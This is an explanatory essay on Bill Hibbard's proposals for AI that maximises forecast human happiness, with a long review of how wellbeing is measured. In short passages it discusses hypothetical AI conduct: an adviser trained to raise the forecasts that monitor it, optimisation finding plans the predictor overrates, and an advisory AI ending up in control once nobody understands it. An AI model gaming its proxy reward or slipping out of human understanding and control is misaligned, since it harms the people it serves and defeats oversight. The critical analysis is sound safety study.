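# Training AI to Predict Human Happiness and Act on the Forecasts

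## The proposal to let AI act on predicted happiness

Happiness prediction is the use of statistical models to estimate how well a person's life will be going for them at some later date. Psychologists and economists call this wellbeing and nearly always measure it by self-report. Many surveys measure life satisfaction, an overall rating of one's life on a scale from 0 or 1 to 10. Researchers also record momentary affect, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. A model that forecasts these reports could help people make decisions. A much more ambitious use would be to supply the goal of an artificial intelligence, which would then do whatever it predicted would make people happiest. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed the second use in 2001 and reworked the proposal over the following seven years.

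### Hibbard's design of 2001

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years. He thought they would develop in internet servers, talk with billions of people at once and grasp the relations among all those people in a single thought. Humans would understand such a machine about as well as pets understand their owners, so they could not check its decisions one at a time. Hibbard's safeguard was therefore to choose in advance what the machine would value.

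The design has three stages. Engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They then fix what those machines have learned into a more capable machine as its "emotional values", by which Hibbard meant the signals that strengthen or weaken a behaviour, so that it does more of what makes people happy and less of what makes them unhappy. The machine was to have no values in its own interest. Finally, it learns to forecast happiness. Hibbard pointed out that investors already used learning programs to predict security prices, and said intelligent machines could likewise "learn algorithms for predicting future human happiness, and use those predictions as emotional values". A machine rewarded for forecast happiness can recommend a hard year of study, whereas one rewarded for the smiles in front of it will tend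 to please people now.

The comparison with security prices makes the task look easier than it is. Markets publish prices continually, so a trading program's forecasts can soon be checked, while a forecast about someone's life in five years takes five years to check. Prices also move when enough traders act on a good forecast. Hibbard came close to this point in the same column when he remarked that a superintelligent machine would be a nearly infallible investor and that this, together with the end of paid work, would make the stock market disappear. An AI that steered people's lives by its forecasts would likewise change what it forecasts.

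He also suggested that machines could learn to predict and value measures of quality of life, such as health and wealth. Hospitals and tax offices keep records of both, so measuring them doesn't require reading faces. But a machine that values several things needs weights for trading one against another, such as health against happiness, and the column gives none. Four years later, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) moved away from complex formulas for wellbeing, arguing that letting each person express their wellbeing through their own happiness best respects human freedom.

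In the column, Hibbard also warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since that could reward behaviour that causes the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose five people rate their lives 8, 8, 7, 7 and 2, for a mean of 6.4. If the fifth person dies, the mean rises to 7.5, which is an improvement by the machine's own standard. Hibbard wanted the machine to follow the model of a mother's love for her children, because she values each of them and puts her energy where it is needed.

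Hibbard's later papers tried to express a mother's love as a formula. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, a 2004 symposium paper, proposed weighting unhappiness much more heavily than happiness and keeping the dead in the calculation at the lowest possible value. If the fifth person dies and is counted as 0, the mean falls to 6.0, so the machine has a reason to prevent the death. In 2005 he added a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, that machines should try to maximise the happiness of the least happy. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rule about the dead, because they stay at the bottom of the scale permanently and nothing the machine does for the living can raise the minimum. Hibbard saw a similar difficulty with people whose unhappiness nothing relieves, who might take up all of the machine's effort. He said that designers should avoid this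 but did not say how. He left the details of such values to politics.

### Learned values instead of laws

The familiar alternative was a set of rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story. These forbid a robot to harm humans, require it to obey them when that does no harm, and let it protect itself when doing so conflicts with neither duty. Hibbard made his fullest case against this approach in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, a 2002 conference paper. He argued that every system of laws contains ambiguities and conflicts that only an intelligent judge can resolve. The laws would protect nobody if machines judged their own cases, and the cases would be too complex for human judges to handle. He compared laws with expert systems, which are programs that follow hand-written rules, and held that the world is too complex for any fixed set of rules.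 In the 2001 column, he imagined a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in the laws that govern it. He hoped that a machine that wanted people to be happy would not want to find any.

This is a good argument against relying on fixed laws, but it establishes less than Hibbard thought. A machine with learned values will also face cases that nobody foresaw, and somebody still has to decide the right answers in the examples it learns from. If one partner in a couple longs to move abroad and the other dreads it, skill at reading faces can't settle whose happiness should give way. Hibbard partly accepted this, saying that machines would have to learn how to balance conflicts of interest and that their human teachers would therefore need to be "sane people with good will toward other humans". In effect, whoever prepares the training data takes over the judge's role. Loopholes may remain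 in what the machine learns, and they are harder to spot than loopholes in a law because a learned value has no text to read.

### From happy faces to long-term life satisfaction

By July 2005, Hibbard wanted machines to value "long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure". *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) then proposed a condition for anyone or anything to have significantly more than normal human intelligence, which was that they must value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

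Hibbard's reason came from the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who held that people who strive for immediate pleasure fail to find happiness, while those with a purpose outside their own pleasure do find it. Hibbard explained this paradox in machine learning terms, saying that people who chase immediate pleasure give too much weight to near rewards and have inaccurate models of what will make them happy in the long run. He concluded that a machine should have a good model of what causes satisfaction and should weight the distant future heavily. The 2008 paper includes these requirements in a general description of a reinforcement learner, a system that learns which behaviours bring reward. The learner has values to increase or decrease, an algorithm for learning behaviour, a simulation model of the world, and a discount rate that balances present rewards against later ones. The simulation model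 produces the forecasts of happiness.

The new wording changed what the machine had to recognise as well as the time scale. Hibbard (2006) was asked what he meant by long-term life satisfaction. His reply, the mailing-list message *Re: Two draft papers*, described people who are physically and socially active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and share curious conversation. He counted what people say and the whole way they live as expressions of their emotions. These are much richer than a smile, which a camera can catch in a second, and much harder to record. The definition also leaves unclear who has the authority to judge a person's wellbeing. In his papers, each person expresses their own wellbeing, but the machine is trained to classify emotions by general human consensus. These two standards can conflict, for example when a man with a loving family and a fine job rates his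 life at 3.

In Hibbard's 2004 design, one set of processes also keeps relearning what humans and their happiness look like, whereas he had earlier treated recognition as something engineers could fix once. People's agreement reinforces this learning. Another set of processes learns how to behave, and its reward is the happiness that the first set recognises. Critics in online discussions had objected that his machines would manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls, and in 2012 he published a note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*.

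### Predictors, labels, rewards and horizons

For example, a nurse who lives near her family and rates her life at 6 out of 10 might be offered a better-paid job in another city and ask an AI adviser whether to move.

The adviser needs a trained predictor, a mathematical function that turns facts about a person into a number, here her likely life satisfaction. To build one, programmers collect records of many people, each with some facts (age, income, friends nearby, whether the person moved) and a label, such as the rating that the person gave two years later. A learning algorithm then adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. If *x* stands for the facts, *y* for the label and *f* for the function, training commonly tries to make the average of (*y* − *f*(*x*))² as small as possible. The label is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for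 the one that matters, and the predictor learns only to match the label. If people round their ratings up out of politeness, it will forecast the inflated ratings.

The forecast's horizon, or how far ahead it predicts, is two years. To train directly on a twenty-year horizon, researchers need data from people who answered questions twenty years ago, in a different labour market and perhaps a different kind of city.

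A predictor succeeds when its output matches the label, even if it correctly forecasts misery. A learning agent is a program that learns to choose actions that bring a large reward. Hibbard's proposal uses the predictor's output as the agent's reward, so training favours whatever action raises the forecast.

Rewards that arrive late are hard to learn from. *Why Are We Conscious?*, a conference poster (Hibbard, 2002), listed the obstacles: time passes between action and reward, the causal relations are complex, and several actions precede each reward. If the nurse moves and reports an 8 two years later, the cause may be the move, the salary or a friendship that began in the fifth month. Hibbard's remedy was the simulator, which lets a machine run through possible futures in its model, where the wait is short, and learn from those.

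The discount rate then determines how much the later years count. Suppose that staying would keep the nurse at 6 for five years, and that moving would give her 5 in the first year, 6 in the second and 7 in each of the last three. The yearly differences from moving are −1, 0, +1, +1 and +1. If each year counts for 0.9 of the year before, they total about +1.2 and the agent favours the move. If each year counts for only half of the year before, the same forecasts total about −0.6 and the agent favours staying. Hibbard wanted later years to count heavily. The decision then depends on forecasts for distant years, and Hibbard himself warned in 2005 that minds are especially non-linear and unpredictable, comparing the problem with the limits of weather forecasting.

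### Informing, monitoring and maximising

Suppose the adviser's predictor gives 6.9 for life after the move and 6.4 for life without it. The adviser can show the nurse both figures, with their uncertainty, and leave the decision to her. She has information the model lacks, such as how her mother's health is changing, and she can disregard the forecast. An error in the forecast does harm only to the extent that she relies on the forecast.

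The company behind the adviser, or a regulator, could use the same predictor for monitoring. Each month the predictor would forecast the life satisfaction of recent clients, and an unexpected drop would trigger an investigation. Errors would cause false alarms and missed harms. This works only as long as nobody trains the adviser to raise the forecasts, because it could then raise them without improving anyone's life.

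Hibbard proposes the third use, in which the forecast is the goal. The adviser picks the facts, wording and timing that lead to the future with the highest predicted satisfaction, and a more powerful system would arrange the job offer as well. The system acts on the forecast without a person judging it first. The search adds a danger because it finds plans the predictor overrates along with good ones. If the predictor overrates one plan in a thousand by two points, that plan has a good chance of being chosen. Maximising a predictor's forecasts may therefore be a bad idea even if they are accurate enough to inform the nurse.

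*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives a reason to doubt that AI can be limited to informing people for long. It contrasts a self-driving car, whose passenger chooses the destination, with an imaginary company called Omniscience, whose AI companions talk with everyone and whose central server builds a model of society too complex for any human to follow. The chief executive cannot listen to an explanation and then decide, so he gives up and tells the server to maximise profits. Hibbard meant the story as a warning about careless goals, but it also suggests how an AI that gives advice can end up in control once nobody understands the reasons for the advice. This is not inevitable. Patients use survival statistics without understanding how anyone computed them, and the nurse could judge her adviser by its record, as long as someone keeps that record.

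### The chain from measurement to action

For an AI to act well on the nurse's predicted happiness, several steps must all work. Someone has to measure wellbeing with a question or signal that tracks how a person's life is going, and collect those measurements from many people over years, including those who moved, regretted it and stopped answering surveys. A model has to learn patterns from these records that also hold for people outside them. It then has to extrapolate to a later date, and to a city and an economy that may differ from any in the data. Errors in early steps carry into later ones, so if the measure misses what matters to the nurse, more data will only make the model better at predicting the wrong thing.

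The fifth step is to compare actions. The adviser needs two counterfactual forecasts, which predict what the nurse's wellbeing would be if she moved and if she stayed. The records cannot supply this comparison directly, because everyone in them either moved or stayed, and people who move may be younger, bolder or unhappier to begin with. A model can predict the ratings of both groups accurately and still be wrong about how moving would affect her. Finally, the AI has to act. Its forecasts must stay accurate when it chooses actions because they score well, and when the people whose lives it predicts respond to what it does.

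## Measuring happiness and collecting the data

A predictor learns to match its label, so its builders must first decide what to ask people or what to observe about them. Government statisticians have faced the same choice for years. By 2023, nearly 90% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, measured life satisfaction in representative household surveys. In its *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being*, the OECD (2025) separates life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. It regards each as valuable in itself and would like statisticians to measure all three.

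### The candidate labels

Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life, or of a part of it such as work or housing. Life satisfaction is the most common form. For the Cantril ladder, a question from the psychologist Hadley Cantril, interviewers show people a picture of a ladder and ask which step they are on now. The top represents the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst. The OECD recommends a scale from 0 to 10 with words only at the two ends, because labels such as "somewhat satisfied" are hard to translate consistently and bare numbers encourage people to treat the steps as equal.

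To record momentary affect, a researcher has to ask people how they feel right now. A question about yesterday relies on memory, though less than one about last month, so the OECD advises asking about 24 hours at most. It also advises asking about good and bad feelings separately, because a person can have plenty of both in one day and a single scale from sad to happy would hide that.

Eudaimonia is the sense that one is living well, meaning that one's activities are worthwhile and that one is competent, independent and developing as a person. Statisticians have less experience with measuring it. What Works Wellbeing's *Subjective wellbeing measurement across the globe* notes that fewer countries measure it and some measure related ideas, such as optimism or self-esteem, instead.

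Advisers trained on different labels can give opposite advice. Suppose the nurse works on a cancer ward, feels tense for most of each shift, rates her life at 6, and says her work is deeply worthwhile. An adviser trained on affect would probably favour any quieter job, while one trained on reports of meaning might tell her to stay.

Faces, voices and written messages can be used to estimate happiness without asking anyone a question. But the OECD rejects proxy answers, in which one member of a household reports on another's wellbeing, and a camera's reading of a face is also an estimate made from outside. Text has a further problem because people adjust what they write to suit the reader, as when a daughter who has had a bad day sends her worried mother a cheerful message.

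### Experienced and remembered utility

Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Modern economists use it to mean the weight an outcome has in someone's decisions, and they infer that weight from the person's choices. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argued that these two kinds of utility can differ and that researchers can measure both. They imagined a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning and uses either toaster indifferently, so his choices don't reflect the pain.

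The basic unit is instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a moment. Total utility adds up these moments over a whole episode, giving each equal weight. Remembered utility is how the person rates the episode afterwards. In experiments, these ratings mostly followed the peak-end rule, which averages the most intense moment and the last one. They would have matched total utility if people had added up their moments correctly.

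Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier tested the rule at a Toronto hospital on patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Patients rated their pain every 60 seconds and later judged the whole procedure. Procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes. The later judgements had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of peak and final pain, but only 0.03 with duration.

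Under the peak-end rule, adding pain to an experience can make a patient remember it as better. Suppose a patient's pain in three successive minutes is 4, 8 and 6. The total is 18, and the average of the peak and the end is 7. If the doctor adds a fourth minute with a pain of 2, the total rises to 20 but the peak-end average falls to 5.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this in a randomised trial with 682 outpatients. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Nobody told patients which group they were in. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the extended group and 2.5 in the standard group. Afterwards, the extended group rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4 on a ten-centimetre line, compared with 4.9 in the standard group. When patients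 ranked the procedure among eight bad experiences, including a visit to the dentist, the extended group also ranked it as less unpleasant than the standard group did.

For any one patient, the extended procedure is the standard one plus some mild discomfort. An AI trained on the sum of momentary pain would therefore choose the standard procedure, while an AI trained on memories would choose the extended one. The case for calling the extended procedure worse rests on the discomfort it adds by design, because the trial's averages don't show extra suffering. The extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer, and average pain was slightly lower in that group (3.5 against 3.7), a difference that chance could explain.

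The memory may also matter because it could affect whether patients return for repeat examinations, which can catch cancer. Patients who ranked colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences were less likely to come back for another than those who ranked it as the mildest (45% against 64%). The trial gives only weak evidence that the extra minutes brought people back. The raw return rates were 53% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for medical history and findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 96%.

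Adding up moments also has problems. *Back to Kahneman*, a 2024 critique, points out that the method needs a measure that captures everything relevant in each moment, and episodes that are independent of one another. A colonoscopy that finds a tumour is not independent of the year that follows. The nurse's move would not be independent either, because its value depends on what it leads to.

The colonoscopy patients also provide some evidence that trained observers can judge much of a patient's pain from outward signs. For 53 of them, an observer estimated the pain each minute in place of the patient, and the peak-end average of those estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' later judgements. But the doctors, like the patients, gave little weight to duration. Their opinion on whether a patient had needed more anaesthetic was almost unrelated to how long the procedure had lasted.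 Hibbard wanted machines to learn emotion from general human agreement, and a machine that learned from such judgements would probably neglect duration too.

### When the scale moves

Every label contains error. People give somewhat different answers when asked again soon afterwards, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. These errors largely cancel out in big averages, but systematic errors don't. The OECD reports that people give higher answers by telephone than face to face, and lower ones on the web, although the size of the web effect is uncertain. A survey that moved online could therefore show a fall in happiness when there was none. Questions asked just beforehand, about income or crime for example, can also affect the answer.

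Over longer periods the scale itself may change. The "best possible life" at the top of Cantril's ladder meant something different in 1959 from what it means today. The economists Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe this with a short equation:

reported satisfaction = (*h* − *k*) / *d*

Here *h* is a person's actual satisfaction, in the units of the first survey, *k* is how far the whole scale has shifted upwards, and *d* is the factor by which it has stretched. At the start *k* is 0 and *d* is 1, so people report their actual satisfaction. If the scale later stretches by a tenth, a person whose satisfaction is still 8 reports 7.3. If it shifts up by two points instead, the same person reports 6.

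A flat series of answers therefore has two possible explanations. People may have become harder to please, so that better circumstances left them no happier, or they may have become happier but also stricter in grading their lives. Prati and Senik say that no study has conclusively separated the two.

Their own method uses people's present ratings of their past to work out what happened if the second story is true. Suppose the nurse rated her life at 6 two years ago and rates it at 6 again today, but gives her earlier life a 5 on today's scale. If her memory is right and the scale has only shifted, it has moved by one point, and her present 6 is worth 7 in the old units. Applied to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, the correction turns a flat trend into a substantial rise. For Ukraine, where average answers were the same in 2023 as in 2018, it gives a marked fall. It also changes the association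 between having a child and life satisfaction from negative to positive. An AI adviser could give opposite advice about parenthood depending on whether its programmers had corrected the label.

The correction depends on people's memories, and Prati and Senik assume that people misremember by the same amount on average however long ago the period was. They checked this by asking British respondents in 2025 to recall their earlier income brackets, which they had also reported at the time. But income is easier to check than happiness, and memories of it are probably less coloured by present mood. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, an earlier paper by the same pair, compared past and remembered satisfaction for more than 60,000 adults in four countries. Happy people tended to overstate how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had got worse. Many more people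 are unhappy in a war. If they remember the past as better than they rated it at the time, the correction will treat part of that memory error as a change of scale and overstate the fall in happiness.

Part of that earlier paper used a German survey in which 11,056 people rated their satisfaction every year from 2006 to 2016. The Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?* reports that these people then chose which of nine line graphs best matched their own decade. A contributor to *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, an online discussion, took the close match between the chosen graphs and the recorded answers as a sign that people had kept the same scale. The match makes large swings in the scale unlikely, but choosing among nine graphs is too coarse a test to detect a drift of half a point, which would be enough to change the advice in the nurse's case.

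### Whether the answers can be averaged

Even on a single date, the answers may only rank levels of happiness. A person who answers 8 is presumably happier than they would be at 7, but the step from 7 to 8 could be larger or smaller than the step from 3 to 4. Suppose both people in one household answer 5, and the two people in another answer 3 and 6. The first household has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the answers 3, 5 and 6 stand for feelings of strength 3, 4 and 8, which are in the same order, the averages become 4 and 5.5, and the second household is happier on average.

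*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) turned this into a general argument against comparing groups. In a survey with three possible answers, and without assumptions about how happiness is spread within each answer, group A is certain to be happier on average than group B only if nobody in A chooses the lowest answer, nobody in B chooses the highest, and the share of A choosing the highest is at least as large as the share of B choosing the middle. Real surveys rarely meet these conditions, because some people in almost every group choose each answer.

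Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang showed that this settles the ranking only if the curves have exactly the same spread. Otherwise someone can stretch the upper or lower end of the scale and reverse it. If the groups have means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and variances *σ*₁² and *σ*₂², the reversal happens once the strength of the stretch exceeds

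*c* = | 2(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*σ*₂² − *σ*₁²) |

With means of 0.6 and 0.5 and variances of 0.5 and 1, *c* is 0.4. Reversing the ranking takes a stronger stretch when the means are further apart or the spreads are more similar. The ranking is therefore most fragile when the groups have similar averages but one is more unequal.

Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held up without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Where the data had enough answer categories, they also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way, and rejected that assumption each time. With only three categories, a researcher can't tell whether men are happier than women or just have lower standards for calling themselves happy.

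The problem also affects an AI that advises one person. Suppose the nurse is certain to rate her life 6 if she stays, and has an even chance of rating it 4 or 9 if she moves. The average for moving is 6.5, so the AI recommends moving. But if a rating of 4 is really as bad as a 2 would be on an even scale, the average falls to 5.5 and staying is better. The usual method of training a model to minimise squared errors treats all steps on the scale as equal, even if nobody has decided that they are.

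Defenders of the scales reply that the assumption of equal steps only has to be roughly right. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues for asking how close the steps are to equal, since a small departure would make no practical difference. Some evidence suggests they are close. Prati and Senik describe an experiment from the 1980s in which Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people to match ages to five labels running from "young" to "old". People spontaneously divided a lifespan into equal intervals of 15 years. If they treat satisfaction similarly, they divide the range between the worst and best lives they can imagine into equal parts. The result is encouraging, but satisfaction has no shared unit like the year.

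Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether people's answers predicted what they did next. They used surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for 20 to 34 years. Each year people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the surveys recorded whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital in the following year. The lower the rating, the more likely the corresponding event was, and the relationship was close to linear except for separations in the British data.

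They also compared the single rating with a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and marital status. The rating explained more of the later behaviour in nine of twelve comparisons, though many of the margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the other facts explained 8.9%, while in Australia the other facts explained more, at 22.0% against 19.5%. The rating's clearest advantage was for job changes in Britain, at 4.4% against 2.0%.

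This is good evidence that the answers carry information, but it doesn't fully answer Bond and Lang's objection. The straight line connects answers with actions, and nobody has measured the feelings in between. The graph could still be straight if feelings rose steeply near the top of the scale but had less and less influence on whether people leave. The main analyses also compared each person with their own average, so they provide little evidence about whether one person's 7 equals another's. And the ratings concerned homes, partners, jobs and health, whereas Hibbard wanted machines to value satisfaction with life as a whole.

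The OECD holds that differences in how people use the scale are no reason to discard the data. As a sensible precaution, an AI adviser could rerun each recommendation with the scale's steps stretched in both directions. If moving beats staying under every reasonable stretch, the nurse can ignore the dispute. If the recommendation changes, the adviser should tell her.

### Where the records come from

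The table lists some of the main kinds of data. Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning in the Prediction of Human Wellbeing*, trained models on the German, British and American surveys, which together cover more than a million respondents between 2010 and 2018. The phone study comes from Kayongo, Malcotti and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology and a platform for high-quality rich personal data collection*.

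| Source | People | Interval | Length of follow-up | Wellbeing label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP) | About 30,000 a year | Yearly | Since 1984 | Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 |
| Understanding Society, UK | About 40,000 a year | Yearly | Since 1991, including its predecessor | Life satisfaction, seven points |
| LISS, Netherlands | About 5,000 households | Monthly online questionnaires | Since 2007 | Life satisfaction and affect |
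| National Child Development Study, Britain | About 17,000 at birth | Several years | Since 1958 | Life satisfaction in adulthood |
| Gallup Daily Poll, US | About 200,000 a year | Daily, with new people | None | Cantril ladder, 0 to 10 |
| University of Trento phone study | 350 students | 30 or 60 minutes | Four weeks | Mood, five levels |

Household panels interview the same people every year, so they can show how a person's satisfaction moved before and after a new job. The German and British panels also record several hundred other facts about each person. But yearly interviews can miss shorter changes. If a nurse moves in March, feels wretched until August and then makes friends, the next March's interview won't capture most of this. LISS can follow changes more closely because its members answer questionnaires every month, though not the same ones each time. The Gallup poll has far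 more respondents than any of the panels, but it interviews different people each day, so it can show who is satisfied and not how any one person's satisfaction changes.

Survey methods also change over the course of a long panel. Understanding Society's predecessor, the British Household Panel Survey, began with 10,300 people in 1991 and added a life satisfaction question in 1996. In 2001 the question had slightly different wording and a scale with faces drawn on it, and Bond and Lang left that year out of their analysis. A model trained on data that includes 2001 could partly learn the effects of these changes to the question rather than differences in life satisfaction.

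Birth cohort studies collect data from earlier in people's lives. Researchers on the National Child Development Study have followed people born in one week of March 1958, so they can relate schooling and childhood illness to satisfaction in middle age. But everyone in the study was the same age during each recession, so the study alone can't show whether a pattern comes from growing older or from the history of those decades.

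Experience sampling collects answers much more often. In the Trento study, students used their phones to report what they were doing, where, with whom and in what mood, every half hour for two weeks and every hour for two more. A student awake for 16 hours a day could report a mood more than 600 times in a month, compared with once a year in SOEP. Such data can show how feelings change with company and time of day, but not how those students were doing three years later.

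The day reconstruction method is less demanding for participants, who divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered using it to measure experienced utility for economic decisions, instead of asking people what they would pay.

Phones and wearables add measurements that need no effort from the user. The Trento app could draw on 34 sensors, including records of app use as well as instruments such as the accelerometer, which took up to ten readings a second. These measurements are mostly facts about the person, and the label for prediction still comes from the mood question. A watch can record that the nurse slept for five hours, but she has to report whether she was lying awake with worry or dancing at her sister's wedding.

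Randomised trials and lotteries are the best way to learn what an action does, because chance decides who gets it. In the American Moving to Opportunity experiment, a lottery gave some families in public housing the chance to move to less poor neighbourhoods, and researchers later asked about their happiness. New Zealand allocates some migration places by ballot. As Prati and Senik recount, Steven Stillman and colleagues found that winners who migrated earned much more than unsuccessful applicants but didn't report higher wellbeing. Stillman's team attributed this to rescaling. So even a randomised comparison can leave researchers disagreeing about what the happiness label means. Trials also seldom exist for a given decision, such as a nurse's choice between two cities.

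### The missing answers

People who drop out of long studies may differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 people move to a new city, and two years later half would rate their lives at 8 and half at 4, for a true average of 6. If half of the unhappy group has stopped answering, the average of the remaining answers is about 6.7, and a model trained on them will make moving look better than it is. Statisticians can give extra weight to people who resemble the missing ones in age, income and so on, but this helps only if unhappy people who stay in the study are similar to unhappy people who drop out.

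Some people never enter the data. In the colonoscopy trial, 682 of the 733 patients approached took part. Those who declined were five years older on average and less likely to have been to college. Kayongo and colleagues selected 350 students from more than 5,000 who had answered an initial survey, then analysed data from 170 of them, chosen partly by how many answers they had given. People patient enough to answer hundreds of prompts may have unusual lives or temperaments. Household surveys also tend to miss prisoners, long-term hospital patients and people who sleep on the street, and someone who is deeply depressed may not open the door. An AI that maximises predicted happiness would therefore have the least data on the people who most need help.

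Even large samples contain few cases of rare events. If something happens to one person in a thousand each year, a panel of 30,000 people yields about 30 cases a year. Few of these will be nurses in their thirties with an ailing mother. A prediction for such a nurse therefore has to rely on data from people in other circumstances, and on a guess about how much the differences matter.

Checking a twenty-year forecast requires outcomes recorded twenty years later, so long forecasts depend on old panel surveys, which help less than their size suggests. In German data from 1984 to 2018, a twenty-year forecast can start in any of 15 years, and all of those periods overlap. The people interviewed in 1984 lived in West Germany, which united with East Germany six years later. Tens of thousands of people went through that history, but their records all describe the same single course of events. Collecting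 more data cannot supply records of situations that have never occurred, such as a city where everyone has followed an AI's advice for twenty years.

Researchers can narrow some of the other gaps by linking records. Redelmeier and colleagues didn't have to ask patients whether they had gone back for another colonoscopy, because they could search Ontario's medical billing records with encrypted identifiers and find a repeat procedure at any clinic in the province, up to almost six years later. This largely solves the problem of dropout for medical visits. Billing records don't show how happy people are, so a similar system for happiness would have to keep asking people how they feel or infer it from their faces, messages and movements.

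Including the people who are hardest to reach would intrude most on privacy, because an AI company would need to observe people who have declined to answer or keep following people who have left. Even the willing participants in the Trento data gave up a record of their place, company, activity and mood every half hour. Encrypted identifiers offer limited protection for data this detailed, since a person's home and workplace may be enough to identify them. Constant observation could also make the label less accurate. If the nurse knows that an employer or insurer may see her answers, she has a reason to report an 8 when she feels like a 5.

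## Adaptation to life events and why people misjudge it

In the household panels, a person's life satisfaction often moves sharply around a wedding or a spouse's death and then drifts back towards its earlier level, even though the person is still married or widowed. Psychologists call this adaptation. Because people adapt, an AI adviser's forecast for next year may differ greatly from its forecast for five years ahead. People who don't expect to adapt will also give the adviser poor evidence about what is good for them.

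### Life satisfaction before and after major events

*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used data from the German panel from 1984 to 2003. It compared each person's ratings around an event with the same person's ratings at other times. Happy people are more likely to marry, so comparing different people could make marriage look better than it is. The study also adjusted for income, health, age and other factors. The table shows the changes in points on the 0 to 10 scale, with men first and women second.

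| Event | Year before | First year after | Third year after | Five or more years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.32 / +0.20 | +0.31 / +0.39 | +0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| Birth of a child | +0.10 / +0.20 | +0.06 / +0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.49 / −0.02 | −0.07 / −0.05 | +0.21 / −0.05 | +0.56 / +0.30 |
| Widowhood | −0.14 / −0.53 | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27 / 0.00 | +0.31 / +0.32 |
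| Unemployment | −0.27 / −0.23 | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15 |

Widowhood has the largest immediate effect, a drop of about one point. By the third year women are back at their old level, and the remaining loss among men is small enough to be due to chance. Marriage adds 0.3 to 0.4 points in the first year, but the gain is gone by the third. These figures describe people who stay married, so failed marriages don't explain why the gain fades.

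Unemployment is the exception. Men who are still out of work after five years remain about half a point below their usual level. Women seem to recover after four years, but that result is based on very few people. Layoffs look much milder. Men lose 0.25 points and women lose 0.14 in the first year, and neither shows a clear loss by the third. Many people who lose a job soon find another. Clark and colleagues also held income constant, so their figures leave out the effect of lost pay.

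Satisfaction often changes before a life event happens. Men, for example, are already less satisfied four years before a divorce. This makes it harder to choose a baseline for measuring recovery. Clark and colleagues included the unhappy years before a divorce in theirs, which lowers the baseline and may partly explain why divorced men end up above it.

Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) also used the German panel in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, but they avoided most of this problem by taking each person's normal level from more than three years before the event. Five to six years after the event, widowed people were 0.02 points above their normal level, married people 0.07 above and divorced people 0.04 below. All three differences could be due to chance. The finding that people adapt fully to these events, on average, therefore doesn't depend on a baseline that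 exaggerates adaptation.

Divorce looks so mild in their figures because German couples must normally live apart for at least a year before they can divorce, and the worst is often over by then. Satisfaction is down 0.60 points in the first year after separation, down 0.17 in the third and back to normal after five years.

People adapt only partly to disability. In Odermatt and Stutzer's data, satisfaction was down 0.65 points in the first year and still down 0.29 points after five to six years, even though the sample included people whose health had improved. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) estimated the recovery at roughly 30% to 50%, depending on how severe the disability was.

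Researchers disagree more about how completely people recover from other events. Clark and Georgellis (2010), in *Back to Baseline in Britain*, found rapid and complete adaptation to everything they studied except unemployment. They saw very similar patterns in a twelve-item measure of psychological functioning, which makes it less likely that people had merely changed how they used the satisfaction scale. Yet Yap, Anusic and Lucas analysed the same British panel and concluded that some changes last a very long time. *Population- and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors* reports only incomplete recovery from divorce, the loss of a spouse and unemployment in German data.

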